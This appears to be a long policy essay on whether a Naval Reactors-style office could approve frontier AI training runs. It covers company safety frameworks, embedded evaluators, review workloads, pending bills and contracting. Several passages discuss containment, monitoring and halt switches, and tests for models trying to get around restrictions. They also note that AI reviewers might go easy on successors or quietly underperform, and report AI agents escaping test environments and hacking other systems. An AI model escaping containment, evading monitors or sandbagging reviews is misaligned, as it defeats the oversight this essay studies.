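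Nobody outside the company had to approve these decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders. The April 2025 framework sets two levels of dangerous ability. "High" requires safeguards before release, and "Critical" also requires them during development. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the text goes back to 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

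An outside office could use some of OpenAI's rules almost as they stand. An inspector can check whether a training cluster has a route to the internet, whether the monitors cover every run that uses tools, and how long a halt takes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the runs it monitors, but a competent company can meet these requirements and know when it has.

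The rules about ability are much looser. In the Frontier Governance Framework, a model reaches the top tier for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The framework doesn't define "many". OpenAI decides by "holistic judgment", which can take time. It concluded on 7 August that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that it had. In between, OpenAI sensibly applied its strictest security rules to the model, but a contractor waiting for a decision would want to know what was still missing. Most of the company's tiers for loss of control are exploratory, and it expects they may change substantially.

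Anthropic has a similar mixture of precise and loose rules. One threshold in its safety policy concerns AI that doubles the speed at which AI abilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's documents on this threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. Zinner explains that both statements can be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about the company's research as a whole. But an office could not easily refuse an application based on either.

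A goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) comes closer to a usable rule. The company pays outsiders to find ways around the filters that block dangerous requests about biology and chemistry, and it promised to build an internal method that would find at least as much as all of them combined. It set the goal in February, compared the two over several months, and announced in October that it had succeeded. An outside office could repeat the comparison, but someone would still have to judge which findings were more substantial, as Anthropic did here.

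Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The September 2025 version calls for a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of these levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also calls for a review before large-scale use inside the company. These reviews are proper decision points, and the review of internal use covers a risk that arises before release. But the levels are again descriptions, and the company decides whether a model fits them and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

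### An imagined recommendation and reply

The exchange below is imagined, including the model, the office and the numbers. It follows the naval letter route, and in it a company wants to continue reinforcement learning from one checkpoint to the next.

The imagined recommendation:

1. Continue training from checkpoint 4 until effective compute has doubled, then stop and test checkpoint 5.
2. Give the model a million tasks, half of them mathematics without tools and half software projects in which it runs code.
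3. Keep every task behind two independent barriers, with no route to the internet. The company's strongest model spent ten days trying to get out and failed.
4. Monitor every action. Staff will pause the run if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes, and a central switch will stop all output within 35 seconds.
5. Expect the score on the hacking test to rise from 40 percent to between 50 and 60 percent. The company treats 80 percent as critical.
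6. Accept the model's conduct as good enough to proceed. In 3,000 tests designed to tempt it, checkpoint 4 never tried to get around a restriction.
7. Note that two engineers would do the mathematics first and test again before adding the software projects. The company prefers to do both together, which saves three weeks.

The imagined reply:

1. The office approves the mathematics tasks, with the barriers and monitoring as proposed. It will time a practice halt on site before they begin.
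2. It does not approve the software tasks. No attempts in 3,000 tests is consistent with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 500 attempts to get around a restriction in 500,000 tasks.
3. Before asking again, the company should test the model 30,000 times after the mathematics tasks, and have a team from outside the company repeat the escape test.
4. If the hacking score passes 60 percent at any checkpoint, the company must stop and write again.

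The office could support some parts of this reply better than others.

| Subject | What the office could cite | Agreed standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Training allowed before the next test | The companies' own intervals | No. In 2025 they ranged from twofold to sixfold |
| Barriers | General standards for information security | In part |
| Monitoring and halt | Times that OpenAI has published | No, but the office could write one and check it |
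| Hacking score | The company's own critical level | No |
| Attempts to get around restrictions | Nothing | No |
| The engineers' minority view | The office's own rules for letters | It could copy the naval rule |

Barriers have the best support in existing standards. OpenAI, for example, aligns its security program with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. But that standard was written with intruders and careless employees in mind, not a program inside the system that looks for a way out. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sketches a government regime in which AI companies would submit security plans for review, approval and inspection. The regime's requirements would be based on standards "(if developed)" from NIST, the US standards agency.

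The refusal of the software tasks has no such support. The arithmetic is sound as long as the tests resemble the real tasks, but no document establishes that 500 attempts are too many. If the company returned with 30,000 clean tests, the same calculation would allow 50 attempts, and the company could fairly ask why the office accepts 50 and not 500. The answer would depend on what an attempt could lead to, how often the barriers fail, and how much risk the office thinks the public should bear. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper from November, attributes this gap to the lack of a common scale. Nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards, but AI has no equivalent.

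The office could still make the decision. Naval Reactors also rejects proposals on judgment and keeps its reasons on file. After a few dozen letters like this one, the office might have its own figure for acceptable attempts and a record of why it chose it. Until then, a company that disliked an answer could call it arbitrary, and the office would have little to defend it with except the signers' experience.

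## Could an office of a few hundred keep pace with AI laboratories?

Naval Reactors developed 27 plant designs in 55 years, or about one every two years. On 18 November 2026 Google DeepMind released its fourth AI model in seven weeks, by the count of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that pace it would release about 30 a year. OpenAI's *Recent news* page lists GPT-6 on 7 October and GPT-6.1 Terra 19 days later. Companies often build several models from much of the same training, so a new model may be far less work than a new reactor. Even so, an office that took two months to answer a letter about one model would still be considering it when the company asked about the next.

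### How many people on each side

According to press reports from 2025, OpenAI had about 3,000 employees, Google DeepMind about 6,000 and Anthropic more than 1,000. Those totals include salespeople and lawyers, and all three companies have hired heavily since. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page that tracks job advertisements, counted 749 open posts at OpenAI on 21 August 2026.

If an office had 300 engineers, as naval headquarters did, these companies would have had about 33 employees for each of them in 2025. The naval laboratories had about 18 for each headquarters engineer. The higher ratio doesn't rule the idea out, because the number of people matters less than how many decisions they send for approval.

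The government offices that test AI are much smaller than the companies that build it. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had a little over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under EU law, had about 125 people. For 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British company spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff, about four times the British institute's annual budget.

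### Reviewers already inside the companies

A few outsiders now work inside two of the companies, somewhat as naval field staff work inside a shipyard. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR company equipment, desks and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and tell the public what they conclude.

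According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR may publish its findings and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can make METR remove sensitive information in certain categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom governments station inside banks. The comparison is generous, because a bank can't remove its examiners. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No", arguing that METR has too few people, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. It also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Rickover worried about such ties too, and told a representative at a contractor's site, "You're not even to let your dogs get friendly with their dogs" (quoted in Yang,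 *Rickover's Lessons*).

The agreements at OpenAI are narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo can explain publicly what it was unable to examine.
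- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let METR sample checkpoints, read records of what the model did in training, and set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks spent checking whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and cheating.
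- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they may see more than the agreement lists. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that would presumably have covered the research model behind most of the July break-in at Hugging Face. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still get the full report. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it another way.

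In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees it hadn't approved in advance.

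None of these evaluators can stop a training run. They can inspect a company's work and publish most of their conclusions, which makes them closer to auditors than to the headquarters engineers at Naval Reactors. Their reviews do show that a company can let outsiders see checkpoints and training records without giving up its secrets, and they provide the only real figures for how long such a review takes.

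### Is AI development speeding up?

An office sized for last year's work would fall behind if the companies began to move twice as fast. The best evidence that one company has sped up this much comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, up to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

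The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many test scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

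Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR disclosed this in its report and added that it might lose access in future for being this open.

Even so, the access was useful. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which could read the private version, calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The public statement was true, but "about two" would have been more informative.

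Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of its code changes. But by the end of November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains. The two companies measure progress differently, and one may be further along.

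Anthropic, at least, intends to develop AI faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets its securities filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over building AI.

The tests are also becoming less useful. When models get nearly everything on a test right, a better model can't score much higher, and METR noted that this was increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that publicly available models were also improving fast and that their improvement was getting harder to measure. An office that relied on scores to decide when to refuse approval would find them less informative just as it needed them more.

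### An estimate of the review load

If the office had 300 engineers who each spent 1,000 hours a year on approvals, as in the estimate for Naval Reactors, it would have 300,000 hours a year. It could spend them approving only the few largest training runs, at the points where a run can stop and wait for an answer, or approving every significant change a company makes to its training, such as a new source of data, a new grader or a new tool for the model.

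For the first design, METR's work at Anthropic suggests 1,100 hours per decision, based on two and a half people working 40 hours a week for eleven weeks. For the second, the table uses the 24 hours per letter assumed for Naval Reactors. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. The other inputs are guesses.

| Quantity | Largest runs only | Every significant change |
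|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 5 |
| Runs or changes per developer each year | 4 | 2,000 |
| Decisions on each | 6 | 1 |
| Decisions a year | 120 | 10,000 |
| Office hours per decision | 1,100 | 24 |
| Share of the office's time | 44% | 80% |
| Decisions per engineer each year | 0.4 | 33 |
| Share of time if the pace rises 1.4 times | 62% | 112% |
| Share of time if the pace doubles | 88% | 160% |

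In the last two rows, the number of decisions is assumed to rise in proportion to the speed of progress. That is reasonable if the office approves training one increment at a time. A company that used to double its effective compute every six months, and now doubles it every three, would have to stop for approval twice as often.

On these figures, 300 engineers could review the largest runs even if the pace doubled. They could barely review every change at today's pace, and a 1.4-fold increase, METR's lower figure, would overwhelm them.

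The second design is much closer to naval practice, in which headquarters mostly approves small changes to familiar plants. The first design, approving only the largest runs, is more like the director's permission for a new reactor to start its first chain reaction. That permission is useful because his staff have already approved the valves, alloys and operating procedures, whereas nobody outside the company would have reviewed the equivalent parts of a training run.

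The 1,100 hours could easily be too low. METR was answering one question about one company, but an approval would have to cover hacking, biological weapons, containment and the model's behavior. Apollo's six people will spend about 4,000 hours on a single family of risks. At 4,000 hours per decision, the largest runs alone would take 160 percent of the office's time, and at 2,500 hours they would take all of it.

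Waiting may be a worse problem than total hours. If each of the six decisions on a run took eleven weeks, and the company stopped for all of them, the reviews would add 66 weeks. To answer in one week, the office would need about 28 people working full time on each review. It could handle about five such reviews at once, and 120 decisions a year would average just over two a week, but requests would probably bunch because companies watch each other and tend to release models close together. Putting eleven times as many people on a review also wouldn't make it eleven times faster. The practical solution would be to keep a resident team at each company that follows a run from the start and has done most of the reading before the request arrives.

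The estimate for the second design has the opposite weakness and may be too low. A naval engineer can answer a letter in a couple of days because the specification already exists. If one AI letter in ten raised a new question and took five times as long to answer, the average time per letter would rise from 24 hours to about 34, and the work would take 112 percent of the office's time at today's pace.

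Sending the office only the unfamiliar changes would give it better questions to work on, but might not save it any time. Suppose the companies handled 8,000 routine changes themselves under written rules and sent the office the other 2,000. At 120 hours each, those would take 240,000 hours, the same as all 10,000 took before.

### Few developers to watch

The small number of developers is the strongest reason to think an office of a few hundred could cope. The FAA deals with many manufacturers and Naval Reactors with six shipyards, but only about five companies train frontier models. Khan argues that, with so few, government assessment could be quicker and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch.

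METR has already shown that one small organization can work across several companies. In one month, its staff assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. A permanent office could repeat this every few months and would notice when one company fell behind the others.

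But that was a voluntary pilot, and nobody was waiting for permission to proceed. Approval is harder because the reviewer has to decide by a deadline, and a wrong refusal costs the company money. In June, OpenAI proposed a federal framework under which CAISI would test models before release, but a company could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan writes that this check would bind companies only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

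The number of large runs could also stop being a good guide. Reinforcement learning and better methods can make a model much more capable without another large pretraining run, so a company could produce a dangerous model through a series of medium-sized steps that each fall below the office's threshold. Counting effective compute across the whole series would catch some of these cases.

### Letting AI do the reading

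AI could do much of the office's reading. It could search a million training records for attempts to get around a restriction, rerun the company's calculations, or compare a recommendation with every earlier letter on the subject. METR used Anthropic's AI in its own study, mostly to analyze data. If such tools halved the time for each letter, the office could review every change at double today's pace and still use only 80 percent of its time.

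The companies would have the same AI tools as the office. A company that can produce a recommendation in an hour may send more and longer ones, which would use up part of the time the office saves. A person would still have to concur, because nobody can hold a model responsible for its judgment. If engineers began to sign whatever the model drafted, the office would appear fast but understand little of what it approved.

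The office could check its AI reviewer by having engineers pick 300 letters a year at random and review them again from the beginning. At 24 hours each, that would take 7,200 hours, or about 2 percent of the office's time. If the engineers found no mistakes, they could be 95 percent confident that the AI was getting fewer than 1 percent of letters wrong. That could still mean almost 100 mistakes in 10,000 letters, and a random sample is likely to miss the rare letter that matters most. Planting faults in some letters and seeing whether the AI finds them would be a better test for such cases.

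All this assumes the AI reviewers perform as well as they can. The best reviewing models come from the companies under review, and a model might review its own successor too leniently, or do poor work without disclosing it. A partial remedy could be to use one company's model to check another company's run, much as Rickover set one contractor's engineers against another's. The models would have to run inside a secure site to keep secrets from passing between rivals. Different companies' models may also miss the same problems, since they learn from much of the same text. The check would still be worth having, because at present nobody in the AI industry checks a rival's work as Knolls checks Bettis's.

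### Pay and training

OpenAI's British staff cost about £2.3 million each in 2025. That figure includes share awards, which rise with the company's value, and a few very large awards may account for much of it. Matching it for 300 engineers would cost an office about £700 million a year. Naval Reactors is currently requesting about $292,000 for each of its Energy Department posts, including training and expenses.

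An office probably wouldn't need to match OpenAI's pay. Some people will take less money for work they think is important, and METR has hired skilled researchers as a nonprofit. The industry could also afford the sums involved. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, or at least $400 million a year between them.

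Keeping people may be harder than hiring them. During METR's study at Anthropic, a member of its team discussed a job there, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. An office of 300 would face the same problem constantly, because its best engineers would work beside people earning several times as much. Reviewers also can't hold shares in the companies they review, so the office would have to make up for the missing equity in cash or offer lower total pay.

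The companies may also have trouble hiring some of these people. FirstIn's list of OpenAI's longest-open job advertisements includes one for a safety training researcher, open for more than three years, and one for an alignment researcher, open for two. This is weak evidence of a shortage, because a company may leave an advertisement up permanently so that good people keep applying.

Rickover dealt with a shortage by training his own people. According to Yang, each engineer Rickover hired had to submit a plan for 854 hours of study, which takes about a year at 16 hours a week. Rickover also worked with the Oak Ridge laboratory on a one-year course in reactor technology that produced about 100 graduates a year for the whole industry, including the contractors. An AI office could set up something similar, but filling 300 posts at that rate would take three years even if every graduate joined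 the office. By then, much of what the first class had learned would be out of date, whereas reactor physics changed slowly enough for a textbook to remain useful throughout an engineer's career.

### Relying on the companies' own evidence

Any small office would depend on tests that the companies run, much as naval headquarters depends on its laboratories' calculations. To do that safely, the office would need to recognize a weak argument and be able to have tests repeated.

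Outside reviewers of AI can already do the first of these. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed little risk of automating AI research, and found that the company's survey evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw passages left out of the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

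Repeating the work is harder. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, warned that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, and that evaluators who test the model without its surrounding software may misjudge what the whole system can do, according to EconoTimes. An office would therefore need its own computing power and secure access to the weights, or the right to run its tests on the company's machines.

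The office can't ask anyone to repeat a test that doesn't exist. Khan lists four dangers that OpenAI's proposed framework was meant to cover and points out that two of them, loss of control and AI that improves itself, have no accepted method of measurement. OpenAI proposed that CAISI develop the methods together with the companies it would be measuring. Naval Reactors also learned from its contractors, but it could test its requirements on a land-based reactor and spend years on a design. An AI office would have to write its requirements while answering letters from the laboratories.

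Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a reason not to wait for better tests. Much of the danger depends on a company's procedures, which an engineer can check today without being able to measure a model's intentions. If an office began with containment, monitoring and the power to halt a run, its few hundred people would be working on the questions they could judge most easily.

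## What powers would such an office need, and who could give them?

If Bettis ignored a refusal and put the new alloy in its valves anyway, the government could stop paying the company that runs the laboratory and hire another, while keeping the buildings, the drawings and probably most of the staff. An AI company that ignored a refusal would still have its own money, computers, customers and model, so an AI office would also need a way to enforce its refusals.

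### What stands behind a naval refusal

The government owns the Bettis and Knolls laboratories, so in 2018 it could put a new company in charge of both without building new ones. Shareholders own the leading AI companies. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a value of $1.3 trillion. That is more than 500 times the Energy Department's latest yearly budget request for Naval Reactors, so a government is unlikely to buy the company outright.

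The government could buy part of an AI company. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that senior Trump administration officials had discussed taking stakes in the big AI companies, and that Sam Altman had floated the idea of OpenAI giving up shares voluntarily. A minority shareholder can vote for directors but can't send back a training plan. Owning shares would also give the government a reason to want the next model released quickly.

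Naval Reactors is the laboratories' only customer. An AI company sells to businesses and the public around the world, so it could survive losing its government contracts. It also pays for its own training runs. A delay costs the company running Bettis no money, but an AI company whose run was held up for a month would be paying for idle chips. It might sue or ask a senator to intervene, whereas Bettis would object again in writing.

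The government classifies reactor designs, so a contractor can't sell them or take them abroad, and headquarters can ask to see anything. In AI, the companies hold the secrets. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the National Security Agency urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards because of new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. An AI office would need a legal right to see checkpoints, training records and internal messages, which outside evaluators now see only in part and with the company's permission.

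Naval Reactors is also backed by a statute, and an AI office could not rely on a presidential order instead. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority from Congress to do so. A president can organize the government's own staff, as Reagan did in 1982. The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from industry and require companies to fill its orders first, and President Biden used it to make AI companies report large training runs. But the act probably would not let the government refuse one.

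Control over computing might partly replace ownership. A frontier run needs a very large number of chips working together for weeks, which is hard to hide. A law could forbid data center owners to run jobs above a certain size without an approval letter, and let inspectors check. This would work best where the data center and the AI company have different owners, because a company that trains on its own machines would be policing itself.

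### Licensing by law

A licensing requirement makes an activity illegal until the government permits it, and the timing of that permission matters a great deal. Under the traditional procedure for civilian nuclear power, a company needs one permit before it builds a reactor and a second before it runs it. Most current AI proposals include something like the operating permit but not the construction permit.

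According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI once openly advocated licensing frontier models, but the federal government then turned against regulation and the emerging consensus settled on companies publishing their safety frameworks. In 2026 Congress began to consider stronger measures. Hashim, Irwin and Ford, who write the newsletter Transformer, compared the three main bills on 4 December. The bills, none of which is law, would all set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

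Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require a company to get a license before releasing an advanced model. The government would rely on independent organizations to check the models instead of testing them itself. Because the license covers release, a company could train a model and use it internally before getting one.

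The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, and the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

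The SAFE draft is also the only one of the three bills that directly addresses the pace of development. CAISI, the government's model-testing center, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing a model. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues note would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers cover training, but a company that stayed within its limits could start a run without asking, so the powers work more like a specification than a reply to a recommendation.

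The SAFE draft would make emergency orders available almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. At its recent pace, Google DeepMind would release about 45 models in that time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

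Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Like MONITOR, it relies on independent organizations to do the checking, and it sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan published a section-by-section summary on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision adds AI that improves itself to the categories of catastrophic risk. This risk most needs somebody to step in before release, because a model can help build its successor without ever leaving the company.

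The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, Roll Call reports in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This resembles the power of Rickover's representative in the Shippingport control room, but without the years of design approval that came before it. Another bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

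Under a European Union law, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A company with $50 billion in yearly sales would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 training operations. That notice can arrive before training ends, but the company doesn't have to wait for an answer.

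The Act also exempts research on models that are not yet on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The outcome may show whether the Act's powers apply before a model is released.

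| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Where the government could first say no |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | During development, through limits on growth; then before internal use |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed in the House | When an evaluation finds a model dangerous |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | In an emergency |
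| EU AI Act | In force | Mainly when a model reaches the European market |
| Amodei's proposal | An essay | Before a risky training run |

The proposal in the last row comes closest to naval sign-off. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR's study at Anthropic took eleven weeks (77 days), so a review of that depth would just about fit.

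David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to control, Axios reported in December. He has a point, because a rich company can afford reviews that would put a small one out of business, and the leading companies are the ones asking for rules. Anthropic had also given critics a reason to distrust it. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

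But the draft suggests a different danger from the one Sacks described. A company may gain more from a weak law that heads off a strong one than from a strict law that burdens its rivals. Anthropic would have little to gain from an office that could refuse its own training runs, unless it wrote the standards. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to Senate leaders that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding standards. The coalition also asked for mandatory, independent audits in the letter, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). A law that applied only to the very largest runs would address most of the rest of Sacks's objection, since small companies would never have to deal with the office.

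### Working for the government under contract

The government could also get the power to refuse approval by paying for the work. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI that matches people at all mental work, with multiyear contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the companies would end up in a government project through something like defense contracting. Both mainly wanted to stay ahead of China. That urgency doesn't rule out a strong approving office, since Rickover was in a hurry too, but neither proposal would create one unless the contracts provided for it.

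The contract would have to forbid any run above an agreed size, and any training past an agreed checkpoint, without the office's written approval. It should also treat no reply as a refusal. If a company could go ahead whenever the office missed a deadline, it could avoid review by sending more requests than the office could handle.

The contract would probably have to cover the company's costs. Suppose a run costs $5 billion and a two-month review adds 10 percent. Under a fixed-price contract, the company would lose $500 million by waiting, so it would have reason to dispute every question. Under a naval-style contract, the public would pay the $500 million and the company would collect the same fee. The company would still lose whatever it could have earned by selling the model during the delay, a loss that a laboratory with one customer doesn't face. Westinghouse separated its naval work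 from its commercial business by creating a division that did only atomic work. An AI company could separate its frontier training in the same way, but its commercial side would keep asking for the results.

A company paid a fixed fee could not offer its staff shares that might multiply in value, so the contract would have to allow very high salaries, or some people would leave. The contract should also protect engineers who object. OpenAI fired three employees in October, and *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes one who believed it was "for prioritizing safety" over the company's near-term interests. That is only one side's account, but an office that relies on hearing minority views, as naval headquarters did over the heat pipes, can't leave the company free to fire the engineers who hold them.

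Ownership of the models may be the hardest clause to agree on. If the government replaces the contractor at Bettis, it keeps the designs. A dismissed AI company would keep the weights, the training code and the data needed to continue the work unless the contract gave them to the government. The company would want to go on selling its older models, which would contain much of the same know-how. The parties could agree that everything developed after a certain date, or above a certain level of ability, belongs to the government. Shareholders in a trillion-dollar company would want a great deal of money in return.

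### Voluntary agreement

Voluntary arrangements are quicker because they don't require a new law. In June President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary evaluation of frontier models and early government access to them, according to Transformer. In October the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. By early December it had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, so that approach may already be less than fully voluntary.

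An informal arrangement of this kind can reach further into development than a statute because the company can agree to anything, but it can also end when the company or the president changes course. Schiff, who wants independent monitors inside the companies, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation can require every company to have them.

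Companies could make a voluntary agreement harder to leave by signing contracts with their cloud providers that bar any large run from starting without the office's letter, or by depositing money that they would lose if they started one without it. Rivals who agree to slow down together risk breaking competition law, but the Defense Production Act gives them a defense for some government-approved agreements. Even so, the companies that signed would know that any company that refused could train whatever it liked.

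### A project shared by several states

Allies have shared naval propulsion technology, but they have not shared the power to approve it in the same way. Britain's first nuclear submarine, HMS Dreadnought, used an American reactor supplied under a 1958 agreement, and the British then designed their own. Under the AUKUS agreement with Australia, the United States and Britain plan to supply reactors as complete, welded units that never need refueling, so Australian crews will operate reactors whose core design Australian engineers did not approve.

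A joint AI project would need new arrangements, starting with how it chose a director. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency appoints its head for four years, with the approval of all the member states. The rules for removing a director would matter as much as those for appointing one, because a state that disliked a refusal might try to get rid of the person who signed it. The participating states could copy the naval rule that no single superior can cut the director's term short, and let a deputy act whenever they couldn't agree on a successor.

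States would also have to decide whose engineers can refuse a proposal and how many refusals would block it. Suppose there are five members, and each member's reviewers would refuse 5 percent of proposals independently of the others. If one refusal were enough, about 23 percent of proposals would fail, or 27 of the 120 decisions a year in the earlier estimate. If it took two, about 2 percent would fail, or roughly three a year. In practice, the reviewers would read the same evidence and often object to the same things, so the difference between the two rules would be smaller.

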